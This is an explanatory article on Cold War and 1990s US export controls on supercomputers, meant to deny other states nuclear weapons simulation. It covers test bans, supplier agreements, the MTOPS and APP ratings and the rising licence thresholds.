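# Export controls on supercomputers to deny nuclear weapons simulation, and what they imply for AI chip controls

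## What were supercomputer export controls meant to prevent?

From the Cold War onwards, American companies needed their government's permission to sell the fastest computers to many foreign buyers. The rules covered high-performance computers (HPCs), defined by a speed threshold that rose constantly. One of the main aims was to keep other states from using simulations to design, improve and maintain nuclear weapons. In *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, Fitzwater (1991) said after talks between Washington and Tokyo that both governments saw supercomputers as a strategic concern, "particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles". The US Commerce Department ran these rules and now runs the American limits on AI chip exports that grew out of them.

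### Licences, items and buyers

A supercomputer is a dual-use good, a civilian product that also has military applications. A machine that forecasts the weather or simulates car crashes can also model a nuclear explosion. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) tried to sort the uses by military importance. (One co-author headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons centre.) They put drug design and astronomy at the harmless end, and cryptography and submarine tracking at the other, as work of great military but little economic importance. Much of what industry wanted to do fell in between, such as modelling combustion, the airflow around vehicles or the behaviour of new materials. A ban on all sales would have lost exporters the sales for these intermediate uses, while free trade would have let weapons laboratories buy the machines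 as easily as civilian users.

Governments usually deal with this through export licences. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, describes the American system as one of managing risk, since some goods and destinations are more dangerous than others. An exporter who needs a licence applies to the government and waits for a decision on that particular sale. Under a licence exception, the exporter certifies that a sale meets published criteria and ships without an individual review. When officials loosened computer controls in the 1990s, they often did it by letting faster machines qualify for an exception.

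Governments can require an export licence because of the item, the buyer or the intended use. Under an item control, any computer rated above a performance threshold needs a licence for certain destinations, whoever the buyer is. (Until 2006 the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS.) A buyer control applies to particular customers. For example, the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. Under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative of 1990, which controlled exports by intended use, exporters had to apply for a licence whenever the Commerce Department told them that a product might end up in a weapons programme, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998).

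An item control is easy to apply, because a seller can read a computer's speed rating off a data sheet, but it goes out of date as computers improve and it restricts harmless customers as well as dangerous ones. A buyer control doesn't go out of date this way, but it requires knowing who the customer is and what will happen to the machine after delivery, and a front company or a quiet resale can defeat it. The American rules of 1996 combined the two for Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, by requiring a licence for military buyers at a lower speed than for civilian ones. Critics attacked this distinction before it took effect. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), a newspaper article by an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, quoted a US official who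 saw no real difference between civilian and military buyers in countries like China and Russia.

US law lets the President impose licence requirements on national security or foreign policy grounds, and lift them. The Commerce Department administers the law with help from the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, according to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*. The Energy Department's view matters here because it runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In November 1997, Congress gave the other departments more than an advisory role. Exporters then had to notify Commerce before shipping computers above a set speed to Tier 3 countries, and if any of the four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 briefing for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

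The departments disagreed about how much to control, and the Defense Department changed sides. According to Johnston, it spent the late 1980s delaying and weakening attempts to relax the rules. By 1995, the Wisconsin Project reported, it was leading the push to relax them, with the Commerce Department in support and the Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed.

### Test bans and simulation

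For decades, nuclear states tested weapon designs by exploding them, but a series of treaties restricted these tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all but underground tests. A Soviet-American treaty of 1974 banned explosions of 150 kilotons or more, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, on 10 September 1996, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

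The treaty has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but it is not in force. All 44 states on a special list must ratify it first. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* names nine whose ratification is still needed, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Most governments have behaved as if the ban applied. Only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. That restraint now looks less secure. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The United States had carried out no explosive test by September 2026.

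A laboratory that cannot test a weapon has to calculate how it would behave. Its programmers write codes that model the physics of the explosion, then check them against measurements from old tests. If a code reproduces those measurements, designers have some reason to trust it for similar devices. *Advanced Simulation and Computing Campaign*, a US Energy Department budget document, explains that older American models stayed within or close to the range of the underground test data, while newer ones aim to predict how a device would behave well outside it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing* describes using such codes to certify American weapons without nuclear testing. The codes still need data from old tests. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that few countries have tested and that those countries guard their results closely, so computing power alone cannot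 simulate a test successfully. For a country that has the data, fast computers can reduce or eliminate the need for tests and make its progress easier to hide.

The argument for export controls was that if countries had to replace nuclear tests with computing, withholding computers would hinder their weapons programmes. The Wisconsin Project told Japanese readers a year before the test-ban treaty that once China and Russia signed, they would depend entirely on computer modelling to maintain their arsenals, so the United States and Japan had no good reason to help. This overstated their dependence, since stockpile maintenance also draws on non-nuclear experiments and inspections of ageing weapons. A June 1998 Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, supported a more qualified version of the argument. It found that high-performance computers would help China's programme most, particularly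 under a complete test ban. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much, though computers could still increase its confidence in its stockpile.

This worry differs from the one about new nuclear states, though the two were often confused. Fitzwater's 1991 statement singled out countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Senator John Glenn, whom Johnston quotes, had warned in 1989 that a country could build an arsenal without exploding a device. But a new nuclear state has no test data to check its codes against, so the simulation argument is weaker there than Glenn's warning suggests. The argument is strongest for a state that has some test data and wants more. Even then, a government that cannot simulate its weapons has more reason to keep testing them, so denying it supercomputers may undermine the test ban that gave the controls their purpose.

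### The suppliers' agreements

Refusing to sell achieves little if the customer can buy elsewhere. The term in American law is "foreign availability", which means that buyers can get comparable goods without restriction from outside the United States, in enough quantity to make the controls useless. The United States government therefore needed other suppliers to refuse the same customers.

The oldest arrangement for controlling supercomputer exports was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies founded in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's sales. CoCom was poorly suited to preventing nuclear proliferation because it targeted the Communist bloc, and several governments with nuclear ambitions were outside that bloc. The United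 States used its own licensing powers against some of them, including France in the 1960s and India in the 1980s.

For a while, US export controls were nearly enough on their own. Cray Research, an American company, brought out the first high-performance computers in the mid-1970s, by Johnston's account, and had no serious foreign rival until Japanese firms learned to build comparable machines in the early 1980s. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries under an arrangement officials called the Supercomputer Regime. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly for non-proliferation. It extended controls to the non-Communist countries that CoCom did not cover. Under the 1991 revision, each government would consult the other before every supercomputer export to a country of concern.

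The controls also covered how a machine was used after its sale. Under the American Supercomputer Safeguards Plan, which Goodman and colleagues describe, the operators of an exported machine had to keep nationals of restricted countries away from it, control passwords strictly, run only approved applications and keep it disconnected from all networks and remote terminals. They also had to inspect usage logs every day and record how each program ran. The logs showed who had run a program and for how long, but even a careful inspector could not reliably tell from them what problem the program was solving.

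Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s. Early supercomputers were large and few, and they needed prolonged support from the manufacturer, which made it hard to acquire or run one in secret. Even in the early 1990s, only a little over 300 of Cray's main line of computers were installed. But the arrangement between the United States and Japan was under some strain. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced its rules more loosely, and in 1993 the United States raised its threshold without Japan's agreement. Japan protested and raised its own threshold by a smaller amount.

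CoCom closed in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, had 33 member states by 1998 and much weaker powers. Members share a control list and report their dual-use sales twice a year, but each decides on its own licences. No member can veto another's export, and a member may make a sale that another has just refused.

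Wassenaar's weakness mattered less for supercomputers because few countries made them. GAO found in 1998 that American-owned companies dominated sales abroad and that their only global competitors were three Japanese firms. One German and one British company competed mainly within Europe. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not get machines above the lower American limit without restriction from foreign suppliers. However, foreign officials said they did not enforce American re-export rules on computers that had left the United States without a licence, and GAO could not establish whether any had been improperly re-exported.

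### Codebreaking and conventional weapons

The controls were also meant to deny computers for military uses other than nuclear weapons. According to GAO, the US government's list of military uses included cryptology, conventional weapons and military operations. The Defense Department valued HPCs for managing battles, missile defence and electronic warfare. Johnston adds that these machines had helped to design American stealth aircraft, airborne lasers and acoustic detectors for shallow water. Refusing a licence could therefore serve a purpose even if it made no difference to the buyer's nuclear programme, and judging the controls only by their effect on nuclear weapons would miss part of what officials wanted from them.

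Those other purposes are much harder to test. When GAO asked which countries would use HPCs for missiles, chemical and biological weapons or conventional arms, and how, officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information. The Energy Department had finished its nuclear study by then. The Defense Department began studying the other military uses in early 1998 and was still working on that study in September, more than two years after the government raised the limits.

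## How much computing does nuclear weapons design need?

The computing needed depends on the weapon, and even more on what its designers already know. Personal computers are enough for a simple first bomb. A laboratory that wants to predict how a modified or ageing warhead will behave, without exploding one, may need machines thousands of times faster.

### The Energy Department's study of 1998

In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the Energy Department to assess the risk of selling Tier 3 countries computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The Department finished its study in June 1998. According to GAO, the study concluded that the benefit of a faster computer depends on how complex the weapon is and, more importantly, on whether the designers have good, relevant test data.

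The Department found that an emerging nuclear state could probably make only rudimentary weapons of fairly simple design, for which personal computers were adequate. In 1998 a personal computer performed at a few hundred MTOPS. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers were making millions of chips of roughly 500 MTOPS (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998). The designers of the first American bombs had far less computing power. During the Second World War, Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated implosions on modified IBM punched-card accounting machines. Limits on supercomputer exports therefore could not have kept a new nuclear state from getting the computing it needed for a first weapon.

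India and Pakistan were further along, having both exploded nuclear devices in May 1998, a few weeks before the Energy Department finished its study. The Department thought the test data might let them make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Part of that range was below 2,000 MTOPS, the speed at which American rules began to require licences for military buyers in Tier 3.

GAO's summary gives no comparable speeds for Russia or for China, which the Department thought had the most to gain. In 1998, a House select committee under Christopher Cox investigated Chinese acquisitions of American technology. It judged computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for two-dimensional models of a nuclear explosion, though it could not say exactly how useful. It estimated that complete three-dimensional models would require one million MTOPS or more.

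### Two dimensions and three

A two-dimensional model reduces computation by assuming that an object is the same all the way round its axis, so the computer can calculate a single slice and treat the rest as identical. Real explosions are three-dimensional, so this always leaves some uncertainty. The Cox committee thought two-dimensional models might be good enough for small changes to a design that China had already tested. Designers would need three-dimensional models to assess major changes or the effects of ageing without a test. Ageing requires them because a material that deteriorates unevenly breaks the symmetry that a two-dimensional model assumes.

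The committee's two figures are far apart because of how such calculations work. MacKenzie's *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories on the Development of Supercomputing* distinguishes two main computing problems in weapons design, mesh computation and Monte Carlo modelling. In mesh computation, which weather forecasters and car makers also use, the programmer divides space into cells and stores numbers such as pressure and temperature for each one. The computer then updates them all repeatedly in small time steps.

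If the programmer halves the width of the cells to see finer detail, a two-dimensional grid has four times as many cells. The time steps usually have to be half as long as well, because in many such codes the results become unstable if a pressure wave can cross more than one cell in a single step. With twice as many steps, the computer has about eight times as much work to do. In three dimensions there are eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, which makes 16 times the work. Making the cells *k* times narrower multiplies the work by about *k*³ in two dimensions and *k*⁴ in three.

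Going from two dimensions to three is an even bigger jump. A square grid with 500 cells along each side has 250,000 cells, while a cube with 500 along each side has 125 million, 500 times as many. These grid sizes are only an illustration, but the committee's two figures, 2,000 and one million MTOPS, also happen to differ by a factor of 500, so they are at least plausible relative to each other.

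Monte Carlo modelling instead follows a large number of individual particles, picks what happens to each at random according to known probabilities, and averages the results. The statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of particles, so halving it takes four times as many. That requires much more computing, but in the simplest cases the particles don't affect one another, so a laboratory can divide them among many ordinary computers and combine the results. A limit on the speed of each machine therefore does much less to stop this kind of work than to stop a large mesh calculation, in which neighbouring cells must exchange data at every step.

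### What a speed limit costs the buyer

A slower computer with enough memory can in principle do any calculation that a faster one can, but it takes longer. The table below shows how long a calculation that needs one day at one million MTOPS would need at lower speeds.

| Speed in MTOPS | Time needed | Significance of this speed in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | Cox committee's minimum for complete three-dimensional models |
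| 10,000 | 100 days | Top of the committee's range for two-dimensional models |
| 7,000 | 143 days | Limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 without a licence |
| 2,000 | 500 days | Limit for military buyers in Tier 3 |
| 500 | 2,000 days | One mass-produced chip |

On these figures, a laboratory restricted to 2,000 MTOPS gets its answer about 16 months late. A weapons programme that runs for decades can accept that delay if it needs only a few such answers. A laboratory that needs an answer sooner can run a coarser model. The work in three dimensions grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so making the cells 4.7 times as wide cuts it by a factor of about 500. The coarser model finishes in a day on the 2,000-MTOPS machine, but it may blur the details that the designers wanted to see.

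The arithmetic is rough, partly because an MTOPS rating describes a computer's raw speed and not, as GAO cautioned, how well it performs on a particular task. Memory can be a tighter constraint than speed. If each of the 125 million cells in the example above holds ten eight-byte numbers, the grid takes up 10 gigabytes, around a hundred times the memory of a typical desktop computer of the time. A machine that must keep fetching parts of the grid from disk will run much slower than its rating suggests.

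Designers also usually want several runs, so that they can change one quantity at a time and compare the results with measurements. Ten runs of 500 days each take almost 14 years if designers need each result before they can choose the next run, but only 500 days on ten slow computers if they can choose all the runs in advance. A speed limit therefore hinders trial and correction much more than a survey of possibilities listed in advance.

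For the largest simulations, delay is hard to distinguish from denial. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2002) announced that it and the laboratory at Livermore had each completed a full three-dimensional simulation of an exploding nuclear weapon, the first of their kind. The run took nearly 3,000 hours, or about four months, on one of the fastest computers in the world. A machine a thousand times slower would have needed more than 300 years, which is longer than any programme would wait.

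But the United States stopped testing in 1992 and had kept its arsenal in service for almost a decade before these simulations finished. So one million MTOPS is better read as the computing needed for a certain level of confidence in the weapons than as the minimum needed to keep them at all.

### The dispute over whether designers needed supercomputers

American officials argued for more than a decade about how much computing nuclear weapons design needs. In January 1986 the Energy Department made the case for supercomputers in a report, *The Need for Supercomputers in Nuclear Weapons Design*, which Congress's Joint Economic Committee reprinted in the record of a 1998 hearing. The Department knew the subject better than anyone, but it also had a stake in the answer because its weapons laboratories were important customers for supercomputers and sponsored their development. A foreign laboratory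 would also not necessarily need what the best-equipped laboratories in the world wanted for their own work.

According to the Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb*, the United States no longer tested any nuclear design until designers had optimised it by simulation on a supercomputer. The group feared that India could use supercomputers in the same way to speed its progress towards hydrogen bombs and the long-range missiles to carry them. The American practice is good evidence that supercomputers are useful, because they let designers discard bad ideas without testing them, but it is weaker evidence that designers need them. A country with slower computers could explore fewer designs, test more often or settle for a heavier and less efficient weapon.

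Jack Worlton, a computing consultant, took the opposite side in a 1990 paper, *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*. Part of the difficulty was that the word "supercomputer" doesn't refer to a fixed speed. Worlton defined it, in a phrase that Johnston later quoted, by the highest speed in scientific calculation that a given technology allows. Johnston noted that desktop computers of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. A laboratory that needed a supercomputer in 1986 might therefore have been able to run the same calculation on a desktop computer ten years later.

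Reinsch built much of the case for looser controls on this point. He told senators in September 1998 that the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships in the American arsenal were designed on computers running at less than 1,000 MTOPS. He was less precise about nuclear weapons, saying that the computing power used to develop every bomb in the arsenal was less than that of many workstations, the powerful desktop machines engineers used. He said that above a few hundred MTOPS, extra speed made no significant difference to designing and manufacturing modern weapons, and that software skill, advanced manufacturing, experience and good test data mattered much more. He added that the international groups of suppliers that restrict nuclear, missile and chemical weapons technology had not thought computers important enough to control.

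Reinsch's history is relevant, but it doesn't settle how much computing weapons design needs, because American designers could check their calculations against more than a thousand nuclear tests. Their record shows how little computing a country can get by with while it is free to test, and the controls were increasingly aimed at countries that had promised not to test. Reinsch also acknowledged that high speed mattered for some uses, including precise weather forecasting, fluid dynamics and particle dynamics. The last two are a problem for his argument because they are closely related to the mesh and Monte Carlo calculations that MacKenzie identified as the core of weapons design.

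GAO was unimpressed by the Commerce Department's evidence that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, meaning an input a country could not do without. Commerce had made this claim to GAO, as Reinsch had to the Senate, but when GAO asked for the research behind it, Commerce cited a single study from 1995. GAO pointed out that the Defense Department took a different view and listed high-performance computing as important for developing weapons of mass destruction, and that American law did not require a product to be a choke point before the government could control it. This was a fair criticism of how Commerce had reached its decision. But most of the Defense Department's examples concerned conventional warfare, and the Energy Department's study supported Reinsch on simple nuclear weapons.

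*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the study that Commerce cited and that the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored, argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if three conditions hold. Some important military problems must be impossible to solve without such computers, or solvable only in a severely degraded form. Countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. And governments must be able to control computers of that kind.

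Most nuclear weapons work fails at least one of these tests. A simple first bomb doesn't require a fast computer. A new nuclear state, with no test data, has little use for a full three-dimensional model. China could make good use of two-dimensional models, but by Reinsch's count companies had already sold thousands of computers of 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. He did not believe that licensing could keep a determined weapons laboratory from getting one. The strongest remaining case for controls was three-dimensional modelling by a state with some test data and a commitment to stop testing, which in practice meant China. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up Stanford study, reached a similar conclusion about military computing in general: hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before, and it was becoming difficult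 to find applications that strongly met all the conditions.

### Why test data and codes can matter more than speed

A faster computer lets designers use a finer grid, which reduces the error from dividing space into cells, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the physics or fill gaps in their knowledge of the materials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coarse grid throws a result off by 2 per cent and poor data on the materials throws it off by 10. A computer 16 times as fast would let the designers halve the width of their cells in three dimensions and reduce the smaller error. The 10 per cent error would remain, and without a test to compare with, the designers might not know about it.

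India's and Pakistan's tests changed the Energy Department's assessment of what computers could do for them because the two countries now had their own test measurements and could learn more from simulations. The computers on the market were the same in June 1998 as in April.

It may also explain why the Department ranked China above both Russia and the newcomers. China had run enough tests to check a code but too few to answer all its design questions. For a country in that position, test data and computing power can partly replace each other. The Cox committee judged that if China got hold of American test data, it could manage with much slower computers.

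Codes can also make up for slow hardware. Soviet scientists had to rely almost entirely on domestically built computers, and according to the joint American and Russian paper by Goodman and colleagues, they put great effort into models, algorithms and software to compensate. The Russian co-authors, one of them from the Arzamas-16 weapons centre, thought this had worked very well for high-priority applications, but they were judging their own side's work, and little of it had appeared in the West. Still, one US Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, yet it had inherited one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Like the Americans, though, Soviet designers had been able to check their work by testing.

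A computer also needs good software to turn its rated speed into useful speed. Goodman and colleagues described a range of Intel machines built from large numbers of ordinary microprocessors. A foreign buyer could obtain most of the parts fairly easily, but Intel had spent hundreds of person-years learning how to manage the system and move data within it, and the hardware was almost useless without the resulting software. A weapons laboratory would then have to adapt its own codes to the machine. In their 1995 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart called the experience of American users a strategic asset that would be hard for other countries to duplicate. They recommended that the government cultivate this experience as well as control hardware, so that rivals would need more time and money to reach the same point.

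The United States faced the same limits when it stopped testing. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, a review of the Energy Department's plans, describes a programme to make up for the lost tests with better measurements as well as more computing. Success was not assured, even with the world's largest collection of test data and some of the fastest machines. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later warned that the simulation programme needed significantly more resources. At the funding levels then projected, the board expected it to reach its nuclear weapons milestones late and perhaps never.

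## How were the performance limits defined, and why did they keep rising?

An exporter applying a speed limit needs a formula that turns a computer's specifications into a single rating, and a threshold to compare that rating with. Between 1991 and 2006 the United States replaced the formula once and raised the threshold eight times. Officials increasingly based the threshold on what the computer industry was about to sell, and gave less weight to what a foreign weapons laboratory could do with those computers.

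### How the MTOPS rating worked

In June 1990 the members of CoCom adopted a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which gives a computer's speed in MTOPS. *Category 4*, the part of the Commerce Department's control list that covers computers, sets out the calculation in three steps.

The exporter started with how many million operations each processor could perform per second. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind scientific programs mostly use, this was the faster of the processor's rates for addition and multiplication. The figure was a theoretical maximum. If a manufacturer claimed in a brochure that a machine could do several operations at once, the exporter had to assume that it could.

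Next comes an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each number the processor handles. More bits mean more precise numbers. The exporter multiplies the rate by

*L* = 1/3 + bits/96

The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so a processor that doubles its speed by halving its precision gets a higher rating.

If the computer has several processors, the exporter adds up their ratings, starting with the fastest, but counts only part of each one after the first. When the processors share one memory, each additional processor counts for 75 per cent. When they have separate memories and exchange data over special links, the share falls from 75 per cent up to the 32nd processor to 60 per cent up to the 64th, 45 per cent up to the 256th and 30 per cent after that. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second reduce the share further. With fast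 links, a machine with 1,000 identical processors has about 353 times the rating of one processor.

For example, GAO gives a rating of 408.33 MTOPS for a 1998 personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip. The chip can complete one floating-point operation per cycle, or 350 million per second, on numbers of up to 80 bits. The word-length factor is 1/3 + 80/96, or about 1.167, and 350 times that is 408.33. In a hypothetical machine with six of these chips sharing memory, each chip after the first would count for 75 per cent of its rating, giving a total of about 1,940 MTOPS. A seventh chip would raise the total to about 2,246, enough under the rules then in force to require a licence application for a sale to a military buyer in China.

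### The 2006 replacement

By the early 2000s the formula was giving misleading results. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, explains why in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Makers of cheap processors had added instructions for sound and video that work on short numbers. CTP counted these operations, which overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The Defense and Energy Departments considered these machines more important for national security.

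Officials had been looking at alternatives since 1999. One was to count processors, and others would have added the speed of the memory or of the connections between processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all of them were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed in December 2005 on a simpler measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States adopted it in April 2006.

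APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies these operations per cycle by cycles per second, then by a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. The sum over all processors, in trillions, is the rating in weighted teraflops.

A computer with 1,000 processor cores, each running at 3 gigahertz and doing eight 64-bit operations per cycle, has a peak of 24 teraflops, because each core can perform 24 billion operations per second. With the weight of 0.3, its rating is 7.2 weighted teraflops. If the cores were vector processors, the rating would be 21.6.

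A vector processor must have at least two vector units and at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more numbers, so a chip that handles only a few numbers at a time doesn't qualify. The Bureau describes the 0.3 weight for ordinary machines as a rough estimate, from a range of applications, of how they performed relative to vector machines. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is at shorter numbers, so APP was a poor measure of the AI chips that came later.

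### What both ratings left out

Neither formula accounts for a computer's memory size or how quickly its processors can reach that memory. CTP made some allowance for slow links between processors, but only below 20 megabytes per second, and APP makes none. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that congressional auditors called MTOPS outdated in December 2000, partly because it ignored memory retrieval times and the connections inside a machine.

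A rating also describes the computer only as sold. By 1995 many manufacturers sold machines that customers could enlarge by plugging in more processor boards. Goodman and colleagues noted in a Stanford study that year that such a system might cost over a million dollars fully equipped, while a version below the limit could cost a few hundred thousand or less. The owner of one Cray model could add processors while the machine was running. Because customers could install the boards themselves, the manufacturer might never learn that one of them had raised a computer above the limit.

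It is unclear how often this happened. Government agencies told GAO in 1998 that they had no evidence that a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine, but they learned about upgrades mainly from manufacturers and might not have heard about an illegal one. GAO suggested rating each computer at the highest speed it could reach with added processors, or altering machines for Tier 3 countries so that nobody could expand them.

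### The limits from 1991 to 2006

At first there was no public limit. Under their 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers and added new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second (megaflops). Manufacturers complained that decisions seemed arbitrary because the terms were unpublished. According to Goodman and colleagues, the Commerce Department responded in December 1988 by proposing a public definition of a supercomputer at 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a mid-1970s machine. In 1991 the two governments agreed on a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

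Ordinary products soon reached that level. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics early in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the office now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, raised the limit from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers using six criteria, including evidence of weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls and its relations with the United States. The table shows the rules as GAO describes them.

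| Tier | Countries | Rule in January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and Latin America | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
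| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

The change removed most of the licensing work. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Even before the change, it rarely refused applications outright, denying one of 459 in 1995, though exporters withdrew 63. The old rules may still have discouraged sales that companies expected the government to block, but these figures don't count those sales.

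The next table shows the limit for Tier 3, the group of countries that mattered most for nuclear weapons. The first two figures are older and define a supercomputer for all destinations. Some increases took effect months after their announcement.

| Date of the decision | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 1,500 MTOPS |
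| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

McLoughlin and Fergusson trace most of this history, and GAO confirms the figures for 1999 and February 2000. The separate limit for military buyers disappeared in 2000. That same year, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited continuing technological progress in the computer industry. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) gave much the same reason for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

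The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, and the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold. Relative to the chips on the market, the civilian limit rose much less. It equaled about 17 of the Pentium II chips in GAO's example in 1998, and about 29 of Intel's new Itanium chips in 2002, which McLoughlin and Fergusson put at 6,500 MTOPS each. The Itanium was a server chip and the Pentium II was not, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the rise matched improvements in the hardware.

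Officials told GAO that they had based the 1999 limits on the expected speed of computers with four and eight Pentium processors, due on the market in July 2000. The CTP formula supports this. It rates four processors that share memory at 3.25 times the speed of one and eight at 6.25 times, so the two limits, 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS, both imply a chip of about 2,000 MTOPS. On the 2002 limit, McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that the government wanted to allow sales of a popular server with 32 Itanium processors.

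The limit rose sharply again in 2006, but a change of unit obscured the increase. For ordinary processors, the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops is a peak speed of 2.5 teraflops. The old limit of 190,000 MTOPS corresponds to about a quarter of a teraflop for a shared-memory machine that does only 64-bit arithmetic, once the discount for additional processors is removed. The new limit was therefore about ten times the old one for such machines, but only about three times for vector machines, in line with the Bureau of Industry and Security's aim of concentrating on them. The Bureau's regulations still define APP.

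### A floor and a ceiling for the limit

The reasoning behind the 1996 limits came largely from the Stanford study. Goodman and colleagues wanted to turn their three conditions for worthwhile controls into a method that officials could repeat every year. They looked for a floor, the performance level below which governments could not control computers, and a ceiling, the level needed for the least demanding of the important military applications above that floor. A limit below the floor would burden exporters with a control that didn't work, while a limit above the ceiling would let foreign militaries buy computers for at least some of those applications without a licence.

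To find the floor, the researchers asked what makes a computer hard to keep track of. Small machines are easier to move than large ones, and cheap ones have more potential buyers. Tracking also depends on how many units the manufacturer has sold, how easily customers can upgrade them, whether sales go through dealers and how old the machines are. One manufacturer told the researchers that customers removed half of its systems within four years, and that it might not know where those systems went. The researchers judged that a widely sold model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once a second-hand market had developed.

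By this test, the most powerful uncontrollable computers in mid-1995 were large multiprocessor machines from Cray and Silicon Graphics, and the floor was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It was expected to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

For the ceiling, they asked people who ran military programs, in interviews, for the slowest computer that could usefully do each program's work. They also used Defense Department data on about 700 applications. They found a cluster of research and development work starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a cluster of military operations starting at about 10,000. The military operations included battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles and weather forecasts precise enough for commanders to use.

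The minimum speed for a given calculation tends to fall as programmers find better methods, while the floor rises with every generation of chips. Once the floor passes an application's minimum, controls can no longer stop a foreign military from getting a computer fast enough to run it. The authors forecast that the floor would pass the start of the first cluster by 1997 and the start of the second before 2000. They suspected that most national security applications were already possible on uncontrollable computers, or would be by the end of the decade. New, more demanding applications could keep the policy useful for longer, but only if foreign militaries were able to pursue them.

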